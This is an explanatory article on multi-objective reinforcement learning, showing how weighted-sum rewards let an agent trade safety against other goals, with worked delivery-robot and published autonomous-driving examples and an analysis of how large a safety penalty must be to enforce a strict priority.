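# Weighted-sum rewards, the trade-offs they permit between an agent's needs, and the designs that block them

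## How an agent with several needs is given a single reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a number that the designer assigns to what happens. Many agents have several *needs*, or things they must keep in order. A delivery robot, for example, has to keep its battery charged and avoid running into people. A designer can write a separate reward for each need, but the standard learning algorithms accept only one number per step. Designers usually combine the rewards into a *weighted sum* by multiplying each one by a fixed weight and adding the results. This sum is easy to write down and train on, but it allows a gain on one need to offset a loss on another, so the robot may run into someone in order to reach its charger.

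### States, actions and the value of a choice

The *agent* is the program that makes the choices, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step the agent observes the *state* of the environment (for the robot, its position, its charge level and where people are standing), picks an *action*, collects a reward and arrives in a new state. The standard mathematical model of this loop is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state and reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*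 (2026) points out that poor state design can break this assumption. If a designer leaves the charge level out of the robot's state, the assumption fails because two moments that look identical to the agent can have different futures.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, each shrunk according to how far off it lies:

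$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), setting $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the agent runs forever, and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

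The choice of $\gamma$ also fixes roughly how far ahead the agent looks, about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to two seconds. At that setting, the penalty for a robot's battery running out one minute from now (600 steps) shrinks by a factor of more than ten trillion. A need that worsens slowly can therefore have almost no effect on the agent's decision, even though the designer gave it a large penalty.

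The *Q-value* of an action measures how good it is to take that action now. It is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy $\pi$ afterwards, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$. Nobody has to add up an endless series to find it, because Q-values at neighbouring steps depend on one another through the *Bellman equation*:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \sum_{a'} \pi(s',a')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')$$

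In words: the value of an action equals its immediate reward $R(s,a)$ plus the discounted value of what follows. The sums average over the states $s'$ to which the action may lead, with probabilities $T$, and over the actions $a'$ that the policy may take there. For the best possible policy, the best next action replaces the average over next actions:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')$$

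An agent that knows $Q^*$ needs no further planning. It takes the action with the highest value in whatever state it finds itself.

*Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the equation with an agent that moves up or down a column of five cells. The episode ends when the agent reaches either end, and only entering the bottom cell gives a reward, of 1. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. From the cell just above the bottom, moving down is worth 1. From the middle cell, moving down gives no immediate reward but leads to a cell where the best action is worth 1, so its value is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Moving up from the middle leads to a cell where the best action is worth 0.81, so its value is $0.9 \times 0.81$, or about 0.73. The agent therefore moves down. With $\gamma = 1$, both moves from the middle would be worth 1, because the agent could still turn round after moving up, and the Q-values would not favour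 either move.

In the column one can work all this out on paper. A robot usually does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate Q-values from experience. Q-learning, a popular algorithm for this, corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence in the square brackets. The reward enters this rule once, as the single number $r$.

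### One reward per need

An agent with several needs has a reward for each, and it is natural to record these rewards as a list, or vector. Researchers call these needs "objectives", and Roijers and colleagues call an MDP with such a vector of rewards a *multi-objective MDP*. The returns and Q-values are also vectors, with one entry for each need.

Suppose a delivery robot with a low battery has three options. It can take a busy corridor straight to the charger, take a longer detour with few people, or stop and call for help.

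| Option | Chance of reaching the charger | Chance of hitting a person |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 99% | 2% |
| Detour | 80% | 0.1% |
| Stop and call for help | 0% | 0% |

These numbers are invented for illustration. The battery reward is 1 if the robot reaches the charger and 0 otherwise, and the reward for people's safety is −1 if it hits someone and 0 otherwise. Each option is a single step that ends the episode, so discounting has no effect. The Q-values, with the battery first, are (0.99, −0.02) for Corridor, (0.80, −0.001) for Detour and (0, 0) for Stop.

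In any pair of the three options, one is better for the battery and the other is better for people. The designer could rule out a fourth option with a 70% chance of charging and a 1% chance of a collision, since Detour beats it on both needs, but none of the three can be ruled out this way. Roijers and colleagues make the general point that vectors of this kind supply only a partial ordering, and that one cannot determine which is optimal without further information about how to prioritise the entries.

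### The weighted sum and why designers like it

A rule that turns the vector into one number is a *scalarisation function*. The weighted sum is the simplest. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for $n$ needs and a positive weight for each, it is

$$r_{\mathbf{w}} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}$$

Roijers and colleagues also require the weights to sum to 1. This is a convention, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number scales every score equally and leaves their order unchanged. For the robot, with a weight $w_b$ on the battery and $w_p$ on people, Corridor scores $0.99\,w_b - 0.02\,w_p$, Detour scores $0.80\,w_b - 0.001\,w_p$, and Stop scores 0. The two columns of the table are enough to calculate these scores, because the expected value of a sum depends only on the expected value of each part. Whether the collisions happen on runs that reach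 the charger or on runs that fail doesn't affect the score.

The main attraction is technical. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, call the weighted sum the most common way of stating preferences in advance, and they give as its main benefit that it preserves the additivity of rewards and so permits off-the-shelf algorithms. Additivity here means that the designer can weight the rewards at every step and then add over time, or add over time and then weight the totals, with the same result:

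$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{t+k}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^k \left(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{t+k}\right)\right]$$

If an agent receives reward vectors (0, 3) and (3, 0) over two steps, with weights of 0.5 each and no discounting, its total rewards are (3, 3), and their weighted sum is 3. Weighting the rewards at each step first gives 1.5 and 1.5, which also add up to 3.

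A non-linear rule can give different results when applied to total rewards and when applied at each step. Roijers and colleagues put the same rewards through the Tchebycheff function, a non-linear rule that scores an outcome mainly by how far its worst entry falls short of an ideal point. With the ideal point at (3, 3), the totals match the ideal exactly and score 0, but applying the function at each step gives −1.515 twice, for a total of −3.03. The Bellman equation builds the value of a whole course of action from one-step values, and under the Tchebycheff function these do not add up to the value of the whole. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes one repair, which is to include the rewards collected so far in the state. This enlarges the state space, sometimes so much that the problem becomes intractable.

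To use a weighted sum, the designer replaces $r$ with $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}$ in the Q-learning rule above and changes nothing else. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes this as the simplest approach to learning from a vector of rewards. The standard theory also applies, because every choice of weights produces an ordinary MDP. An ordinary MDP of this kind always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, without randomness or memory of the past.

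A designer can go wrong with this arithmetic in two ways. The equation above takes $\gamma^k$ outside the weighting, so it requires the same discount factor for every need. Some formal set-ups, such as the one in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), allow a separate discount for each reward, and with unequal discounts the sum no longer reduces to one ordinary MDP in this simple way. The other mistake is to train one set of Q-values for the best possible charging and another for the best possible avoidance of people, and then add them with weights. The charging values are calculated as if the robot will only seek the charger from the next step on, and the safety values as if it will only avoid people. No single policy does both, so the total is never lower than what the robot can achieve and is often higher. Q-values do add up when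 they are all for the same fixed policy, so the designer should train on the weighted reward or evaluate every need under the same policy.

A weighted sum turns several rewards into one ordinary reward. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) concludes that this gains nothing over a single reward function. That is right about which policy is optimal, but there are practical reasons to keep the vector of separate rewards in the program. A person can inspect it and see, for example, that an option scored well because of the battery reward and despite the reward for people, which the total hides. A reader's comment under *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, makes this point and adds that an operator can then change the weights while the system is running.

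### Where the weights come from

In some tasks the weights are already available. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where each entry of the vector is an expected number of kilos, each weight is the current price per kilo, and the weighted sum is the money the mine brings in. But no market sets an exchange rate between collisions and battery charge. Tercan and Prabhu consider cases like the mine exceptional and say that objectives usually come in incomparable quantities, such as money, time and carbon emissions, so setting the weights takes a good deal of domain knowledge and preliminary work. Smith and colleagues list the same difficulty, which they call calibration, among the field's unsolved problems, because some relative scale between the objectives is unavoidable and a bad one lets a single objective dominate. The designer also has to choose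 weights before seeing what the agent can do, and Roijers and colleagues note from the field of decision analysis that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives.

The habit of using one number reflects a broader claim, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. According to Roijers and colleagues, the hypothesis implies that a designer can always find a scalarisation function that expresses what he or she wants, and can then always build an ordinary MDP whose additive return equals the resulting score. With a weighted sum the second step is automatic, as the equation above shows, so the dispute over weighted sums is about whether any set of fixed weights expresses what the designer wants.

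### Compensatory and non-compensatory rules

Researchers who study consumer choice call a rule *compensatory* if a large enough gain on one need makes up for a loss on another, and *non-compensatory* if, for at least one need, no gain elsewhere makes up for a loss.

Suppose a student gets 90 in mathematics and 30 in history, and the pass mark is 50. A school that uses the average passes the student with 60, because its rule is compensatory and the high mathematics mark makes up for the low history mark. A school that requires a pass in every subject fails the same student, and would do so even with 100 in mathematics, because no other mark can make up for failing history. This second rule is non-compensatory only below the pass mark, since a drop from 90 to 70 in a subject would not change the result.

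Shoppers use both compensatory rules, which let a product's strengths make up for its weaknesses, and non-compensatory rules, which do not. Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) describe people who choose by their most important feature first, people who eliminate every product that lacks some feature, and people who eliminate most products that way and then weigh the good and bad points of the few that remain. Lin, Shen and colleagues report in *Non-Compensatory Psychological Models for Recommender Systems* that consumer research has found non-compensatory rules to be more common. This is poor evidence for how to build a robot, since shoppers faced with hundreds of products may screen them simply to save effort. But it does suggest that it is ordinary to want something that no amount of anything else can make up for, and a designer may well want people's safety treated that way.

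Engineers have counterparts to these rules. A lexicographic order ranks the needs and uses a lower one only to choose between options that tie on every higher one. A constraint limits some expected cost. Skalse and colleagues hold that there is in general no straightforward way to encode strictly ranked aims in a single reward that never gives the agent an incentive to put a less important aim first.

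If every weight is positive, a weighted sum works like an average mark, and a large enough gain on one need offsets any loss on another. The ratio of the two weights, the *exchange rate*, determines how large that gain has to be. A designer who chooses $w_b$ and $w_p$ has therefore fixed how much battery charge makes up for a collision, whether or not anyone calculated the amount.

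## Working out which trades a weighted sum permits

A designer who can estimate the separate Q-values of each option can work out which trades a pair of weights permits before training anything. The calculation relies on the fact that Q-values add up when they all belong to the same fixed policy.

### How the separate Q-values combine

Under a policy $\pi$, each need $i$ has its own Bellman equation, with its own reward $R_i$ and Q-values $Q_i^{\pi}$. Multiply both sides by the weight $w_i$ and add the equations for all the needs. The right-hand side contains only sums and averages, so the weights can move inside them:

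$$\sum_i w_i Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \sum_{a'} \pi(s',a') \sum_i w_i Q_i^{\pi}(s',a')$$

This is the Bellman equation of an agent whose reward is the weighted sum. With $\gamma$ below 1 it has exactly one solution, and so

$$Q_{\mathbf{w}}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)$$

An agent that trains on the total learns only this one number. Suppose the delivery robot's weights are 1 for charging and 50 for people. Corridor, which has a 99% chance of charging and a 2% chance of a collision, scores $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$. A route with a 4% chance of charging and a 0.1% chance of a collision also scores $0.04 - 0.05 = -0.01$. The agent can't distinguish the two routes by their totals, even though their chances of charging and collision are very different.

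The property fails for the best policy, because a maximum does not split the way an average does. This is why adding up the best Q-values for each need can overstate what the robot can achieve:

$$\max_{a} \sum_i w_i Q_i(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i \max_{a} Q_i(s,a)$$

At the same weights, the best charging value is Corridor's 0.99 and the best safety value is Stop's 0. These add up to 0.99, but the best single option, Detour, scores only 0.75. Tercan and Prabhu report a related problem with ranked needs, where an agent that learns the optimal values of each need independently ends up with actions that are suboptimal for some of the needs.

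### The exchange rate in the delivery example

Let $\rho$ be the weight on people divided by the weight on charging. With the charging weight set to 1, Corridor scores $0.99 - 0.02\rho$, Detour scores $0.80 - 0.001\rho$ and Stop scores 0. Corridor and Detour tie when $0.19 = 0.019\rho$, which gives $\rho = 10$. Detour and Stop tie when $0.80 = 0.001\rho$, which gives $\rho = 800$. The robot takes the corridor when $\rho$ is below 10, takes the detour when $\rho$ is between 10 and 800, and stops and calls for help when $\rho$ is above 800.

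| Ratio | Corridor | Detour | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.795 | 0 | Corridor |
| 50 | −0.01 | 0.75 | 0 | Detour |
| 1,000 | −19.01 | −0.20 | 0 | Stop |

The ratio is the number of percentage points by which the chance of charging must rise to justify each added point of collision risk. Switching from Detour to Corridor adds 19 points to the chance of charging and 1.9 points to the chance of a collision, a gain of 10 points of charging per point of risk. A robot with a ratio of 50 therefore won't make that switch. It will switch from Stop to Detour, where the gain is 800 points of charging per point of risk.

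An observer who sees the robot take the detour cannot tell whether its ratio is 11 or 799. The difference shows up when the options change, for example if building work closes the detour. The robot then has to choose between Corridor and Stop, which tie at a ratio of 49.5. A robot with a ratio of 30 would drive through the busy corridor, though it had looked careful while the detour was open.

Only the ratios between weights matter, so Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, treat a set of weights as a direction. A weight is therefore large or small only relative to the others. Schmalzried (2024), in *The need of a "self" for self-driving cars*, would set the importance of a car's wheels and bodywork "very high" to prevent collisions, but how much protection this gives depends on the other weights.

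Shi and Knox fit the weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of made-up outcomes. Each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights, and the method picks its questions to cut the remaining range roughly in half. With two needs, there is only one ratio to find. Someone who prefers Detour to Corridor has a ratio above 10, and if they also prefer Detour to Stop, it is below 800. A third question might compare Stop with an imaginary route that has a 90% chance of charging and a 1% chance of a collision. Choosing Stop puts the ratio above 90. This is a much better way to find out what people want than guessing at weights, but it assumes that some ratio fits their answers. If a person turns down every route with any chance of a collision, the estimate rises with each answer and never settles.

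### Trades across probability and time

A weighted sum counts a 2% chance of a collision as one fiftieth of a collision. At a ratio of 50, a certain collision cancels out 50 charges, so the robot will not run someone over for a single charge. But it will accept any collision risk below 2% in exchange for a certain charge. If the robot runs low on battery 1,000 times, Detour leads to about 800 charges and one collision, and Corridor leads to 990 charges and 20 collisions. A designer who finds Corridor's results unacceptable should also object to a 2% risk each time, because both describe the same policy.

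Gains can also build up over time. Suppose the robot earns one unit of reward on every step that it keeps working, with a discount factor of 0.99, and a collision costs 50 units once. Working for ever is worth

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

If the robot can keep working only by hitting someone, and would otherwise earn nothing, the collision leaves it 50 units better off. The running reward overtakes the penalty after 69 steps, or about seven seconds if a step lasts a tenth of a second. The penalty of 50 has to be weighed against all the reward that the collision makes possible, so the wide margin between 50 and the 1 unit earned per step can mislead a designer. Delay makes the problem worse, since the penalty for a collision 100 steps away is worth only about 18 units at this discount factor.

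A collision that ends the episode also cuts off all later rewards and penalties. This discourages crashing if ordinary steps earn positive rewards, but can encourage it if they carry penalties. For example, a robot that loses one unit per step while it waits behind an obstacle can get a higher total reward by driving into it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes this failure in driving agents, where the penalties for a long wait can exceed the penalty for the crash.

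A driving reward in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) prevents a car from offsetting a certain crash with progress made in the same few seconds. It scores driving in stretches of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area during a stretch, the whole stretch scores −5, regardless of progress. The crash also cuts off all credit for later stretches. The car can still trade a chance of crashing against a chance of progress, because the agent still averages over outcomes.

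### The scaling check

One way to test for such trades is to multiply the reward for one need and see whether the agent then protects another need less. At a ratio of 50, the robot takes the detour. Multiplying its charging reward by ten while keeping the collision penalty the same lowers the ratio to 5. Corridor now scores $9.9 - 1 = 8.9$ and Detour scores $8 - 0.05 = 7.95$, so the robot takes the corridor, and the chance of hitting someone rises from 0.1% to 2%. Under a rule that ranked people's safety strictly above charging, multiplying the charging reward would not have changed the robot's choice.

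Testing only one factor can miss the trade. Multiplying the charging reward by four lowers the ratio to 12.5, but the robot still takes the detour. It changes its choice only when the factor exceeds five. A tester should therefore try a range of factors, and include situations where the safer options are missing or yield much less reward.

Because the weighted sum is linear, a tester who has separate Q-values for each reward term under a set of fixed policies can recompute every total at new weights without further training. This shows which of those policies has the highest total. But a larger charging reward may favour a policy that nobody has trained yet, such as one that takes a shortcut through a crowded lobby. To find such policies, the tester has to retrain the agent on the changed reward.

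Designers sometimes scale one reward for reasons unrelated to safety. In *CORAL* (2026), a driving agent trains in stages of increasing difficulty, and its reward for reaching the goal is

$$R_{\text{goal}} = 100 \times \max(0.75,\ d_0/25) \times (1 + 0.4k)$$

where $d_0$ is the initial distance to the goal and $k$ is the stage. The collision reward in the same formula has no such multipliers. A longer route offers more chances to crash, so a bonus that grows in proportion to distance leaves the acceptable risk per kilometre about where it was. The stage multiplier is different. At $k = 3$ the bonus for a given route is 2.2 times what it is at $k = 0$, and with a fixed collision penalty the agent has reason to accept more risk on that same route. *CORAL* also changes the weights of its per-step rewards between stages, which may offset some of this. A scaling check at each stage would settle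 the matter.

There is some evidence that weights matter less than all this suggests. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tried several combinations of reward weights in a driving planner and found only a minor effect on performance, whereas removing a reward caused a noticeable drop. The delivery robot also makes the same choice over most of its range, at every ratio from 10 to 800. This insensitivity is welcome, but it may not hold outside the situations tested. Removing the driving planner's collision terms hurt its performance more on another benchmark with more interaction between vehicles.

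### What published driving rewards permit

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of arithmetic to published rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, often writing to the authors for missing details. For each reward they estimated the return of three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

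Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison score driving to a certain crash above leaving the car parked, although nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. In the reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress adds 1 and total collision damage subtracts 0.00002. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes after 500 metres scores 501 and a parked car scores 0. Leaving the lane subtracts only 2, so the reward for the distance driven outweighs all the penalties from the crash.

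Another of the seven, a reward by Wang and colleagues, scores a crash above standing still because one of its penalties accumulates over time. Crashing and running out of time each carry a penalty of 50. But a car that stands still for the full six minutes is also penalized every second for falling short of its target speed, which adds up to about 6,000. With the other terms included, the parked car scores −3,711 and the crash scores +175. The collision penalty would have to be nearly 4,000 for the crash to score lower.

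Knox and colleagues left discounting out of these estimates, reasoning that it is not usually part of the problem in tasks with a definite end. With Wang's discount factor of 0.99 restored, the parked car scores roughly −990 and the crash roughly +158, so the crash still ranks higher. Discounting could matter in other cases, and Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists it as a separate source of misalignment.

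The two remaining rewards rank the parked car above the crash, but they still permit a great deal of crashing. To find out how much, Knox and colleagues looked for the success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked score the same:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\, G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\, G_{\text{crash}}$$

Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross intersections with a reward of 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Staying parked until the 20-second limit scores −1, a successful crossing in four seconds scores 0.8, and a crash halfway through that crossing scores −10.1. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the probability of success, $p$, is 0.835, so driving scores higher on average even if 16% of attempts end in a crash. At the break-even point, the car crashes about once for every five successful crossings. Each crossing is about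 20 metres long, so this is one collision every 0.11 km.

The most cautious of the nine rewards, from a system called LeTS-Drive, permits one collision every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared this with the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers. They roughly estimate that a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often, so all nine rewards permit driving more dangerous than that driver's.

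These figures describe what the rewards permit, and an agent trained on one of them won't necessarily drive that badly. In CARLA, a successful drive scores 1,003, about twice as much as the crash, so an agent that knows how to avoid crashing scores higher by doing so. The danger arises when the agent can't complete the trip safely and has to choose between taking a bad risk and staying put. Several inputs, such as the speed and the length of the route, are also assumptions, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. But different assumptions would hardly close such a large gap. For the intersection reward, matching the estimate for drunk teenagers would require a collision penalty of roughly 180,000 instead of 10.

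A designer might defend low collision penalties as an aid to training, because an agent that is penalized heavily for its frequent early crashes may learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting with a small collision weight, then raising it to its true value as the driving improves, so that the final policy is trained on the reward the designer wants.

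The written weights can be misleading for two reasons. A need with no term in the reward has a weight of zero, so any gain elsewhere, however small, makes up for harm to it. And if two terms count the same damage, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill, the real exchange rate differs from the one the weights imply. The designer should list what each outcome adds to the total across all the terms before working out any ratio.

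The flaws may come partly from how researchers chose the numbers. In all eight papers whose authors described their design process to Knox and colleagues, researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. More recently, *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) set its weights through repeated training runs, giving priority to avoiding collisions. Such tuning shows that a reward worked in the situations that came up during training, but not what the agent would give up in others.

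No later survey appears to have repeated the calculation of implied crash rates. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the driving papers in their 2024 review simply added the reward terms together, and the checks by Knox and colleagues were the only method for validating rewards that they came across. Anyone can run the numbers on a newer reward, though. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), arriving earns 25, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist costs 15 and hitting another vehicle costs 10. Suppose the car either arrives or hits a pedestrian, with probability $q$ for the pedestrian, and that not driving scores 0. Driving then scores higher whenever

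$$25(1-q) - 15q > 0$$

This holds for any $q$ below 62.5%. The calculation covers only the rewards at the end of the trip, not those for speed and progress. It shows that the reward could not keep pedestrians safe by itself, but it does not predict how the finished car drives, because the paper also has a safe-learning component separate from this reward.

Trained agents respond to changes in the reward, but how much depends on the traffic. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) compared a progress-only reward, an intermediate one and one that also accounts for risk. In the densest traffic, the collision rates were 61.9%, 62.7% and 38.8% respectively. At half that density, the intermediate reward lowered the collision rate to 35.5%, from 42.5% with the progress-only one. Collision rates also reflect how well the agent has learned to drive, so one can't infer the exchange rate from them.

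*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a more automatic way to look for bad trades. The designer models the reward as a set of states with running totals for safety, comfort and progress. When the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety total falls and the other two stop growing. The car keeps the comfort and progress rewards it has already earned, however, and these may still outweigh the penalty. A program called UPPAAL searches the model for such cases before any training. The results depend on how accurately the model represents the car and its surroundings.

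### When needs should be exchangeable

Trading one need against another is not a fault in itself. A delivery robot that refused to spend any battery on avoiding a scratch, or to risk any scratch to save battery, would be of little use. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a penalty for burning fuel discourages a car from accelerating, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. But if the weights are right, the penalty has a negligible effect on how often the car crashes, and the car still saves fuel when it is safe to do so. Knox and colleagues distinguish such trades between outcomes that matter from trades involving rewards that only hint at good behavior, such as a reward for staying in the middle of the lane. An agent that gives up safety to collect more of such a reward gains nothing of value.

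Animals constantly have to make trades of this kind. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, note that animals explore and exploit their surroundings while preserving themselves. An animal must leave cover to avoid starving, but it would soon die if it ignored predators. Behavioural ecologists use the term "common currency" for a single scale for comparing an animal's options, such as their effect on its chances of surviving and reproducing.

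Suppose going out to feed carries a 1% chance of being eaten and removes the danger of starving that day. A well-fed animal with a 0.1% chance of starving is safer staying in cover, while a hungry one with a 5% chance is safer going out. The animal's willingness to face a predator rises with its hunger, although the value it places on staying alive has not changed. The same can happen in a robot with fixed weights. If an empty battery ends all future reward, the Q-value of reaching the charger rises as the charge falls, and the robot will accept a larger risk of collision to get there.

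A common scale makes sense for the animal, because hunger and predators both threaten its life. A robot's battery and bodywork are similar, since both affect whether it can keep working. Harm to a bystander is different, because the robot doesn't suffer the injury and the bystander doesn't benefit from the robot's full battery. Someone can still put the two on a common scale, but they have to decide how much the injury counts, and the animal's case offers no guidance on that.

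Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the scale and pricing each outcome at what people would pay to get it or avoid it. Government agencies put a value on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. Suppose a successful charge is worth $10 to the delivery company and one collision in 10,000 is fatal. Counting only deaths, an average collision costs $1,160, so the ratio of collision cost to charge value is 116 and the robot takes the detour. If one collision in 1,000 is fatal, the ratio is 1,160 and the robot stops and calls for help.

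## Deciding whether a larger weight is enough

The obvious remedy for a bad trade is to raise the weight on the neglected need, and this works for the delivery robot. If people's safety ranks strictly above charging, the robot should stop and call for help, because Stop is the only option with no chance of a collision. Any ratio of safety weight to charging weight above 800 leads to the same choice. The designer gets a strict priority by changing one number, without changing the training program.

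### Why a finite weight can reproduce a strict priority

The same argument works in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Such an environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, which pick one fixed action in each state. With ten states and three actions, for example, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, such policies.

Let $J_p(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return for people's safety and $J_b(\pi)$ its expected return for the battery. A strict ranking selects the policy $\pi^*$ that has the best safety return and, among policies that tie on safety, the best battery return. Let $\delta$ be the smallest amount by which any less safe policy falls short of the best safety return, and let $B$ be the difference between the highest and lowest battery returns. With a weight of 1 on the battery and $\rho$ on people, the lead of $\pi^*$ over any less safe policy $\pi$ is

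$$\left[\rho J_p(\pi^*) + J_b(\pi^*)\right] - \left[\rho J_p(\pi) + J_b(\pi)\right] \;\ge\; \rho\,\delta - B$$

This is positive whenever $\rho$ exceeds $B/\delta$. When two policies are equally safe, the safety terms cancel and the battery term determines the choice, as under the strict ranking. For the robot, $\delta$ is 0.001 and $B$ is 0.99, so any ratio above 990 is certain to work. The true threshold is lower, at 800, because Detour, the closest rival to Stop, gains only 0.80 on the battery.

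A policy that randomises can fall short by less than $\delta$. For example, the robot could take the detour once in every thousand runs and otherwise stop. But the policy's score is then an average of the Detour and Stop scores, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two.

With three ranked needs, the designer can use the weights $N^2$, $N$ and 1 for a large enough $N$. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) describes this as well known for linear programmes, which optimise a linear function within linear limits, and one can write a finite MDP as a linear programme. A proof in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) relies on the same idea. It compares two corner solutions by dividing the difference in their totals by the weight of the first objective on which they differ. After the division,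 the lower objectives contribute too little to reverse the comparison.

The case for large weights extends beyond finite environments. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that move without randomness and must never enter a set of failure states. Sometimes failure is already unavoidable, as when a car is heading for a wall too fast to brake. The paper proves that some finite penalty for failure always makes the best controller avoid failure wherever that is possible, while still performing the task as well as any safe controller can. Any larger penalty has the same effect, so in theory a designer can choose a very large one. The paper also cites a benchmark of simulated robot tasks in which penalty methods outperformed an algorithm built specifically for constraints.

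### How large the weight has to be

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a formula for the penalty that an agent should receive on reaching an unsafe state:

$$\text{penalty} = (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

$R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards per step, $D$ is the longest expected number of steps before an episode ends, and $C$ is the smallest difference between policies in the chance of ending safely. For the delivery robot, rewards range from 0 to 1, the episode lasts one step and $C$ is 0.001, which gives a penalty of 1,000. If the episode lasted 200 steps with the same reward range, the penalty would be 200,000. A penalty of 800 is enough for the robot, so the formula is better treated as a cautious estimate than as the exact limit Nangue Tasse and colleagues present.

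The formula requires the probability of ending safely under each policy, which is rarely known. The practical version therefore assumes $C = 1$ and uses the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. This penalty can grow each time the agent enters an unsafe state, so the agent learns it partly through accidents. Such accidents are acceptable in a simulator but not in a corridor with people in it.

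Discounting raises the required penalty when a mistake takes a long time to cause harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that loses $C$ units on every step after a crash, forever (this $C$ has nothing to do with the one above). Suppose a mistake leads to a crash within $H$ steps. In the worst case the agent earns the maximum reward until the crash, while a safe agent earns only the minimum. The safe action still has the higher Q-value if

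$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss per step must be about 1.7 if the crash comes 100 steps after the mistake, and about 151 if it comes 500 steps after.

### When the threshold moves

Suppose the building's owner widens the detour and the chance of a collision there falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. Detour and Stop now tie when $0.80 = 0.0001\rho$, so the threshold rises to 8,000. A robot with a ratio of 1,000, which used to stop, now scores the detour at $0.80 - 0.10 = 0.70$ and takes it. If the risk falls to 0.001%, the threshold rises to 80,000. Whatever weight the designer picks, some environment has a safety gap too small for that weight to make the robot stop. A designer who knows every building where the robot will work can calculate the threshold for each and use the largest, but a designer who sells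 the robot to strangers won't know which buildings to include.

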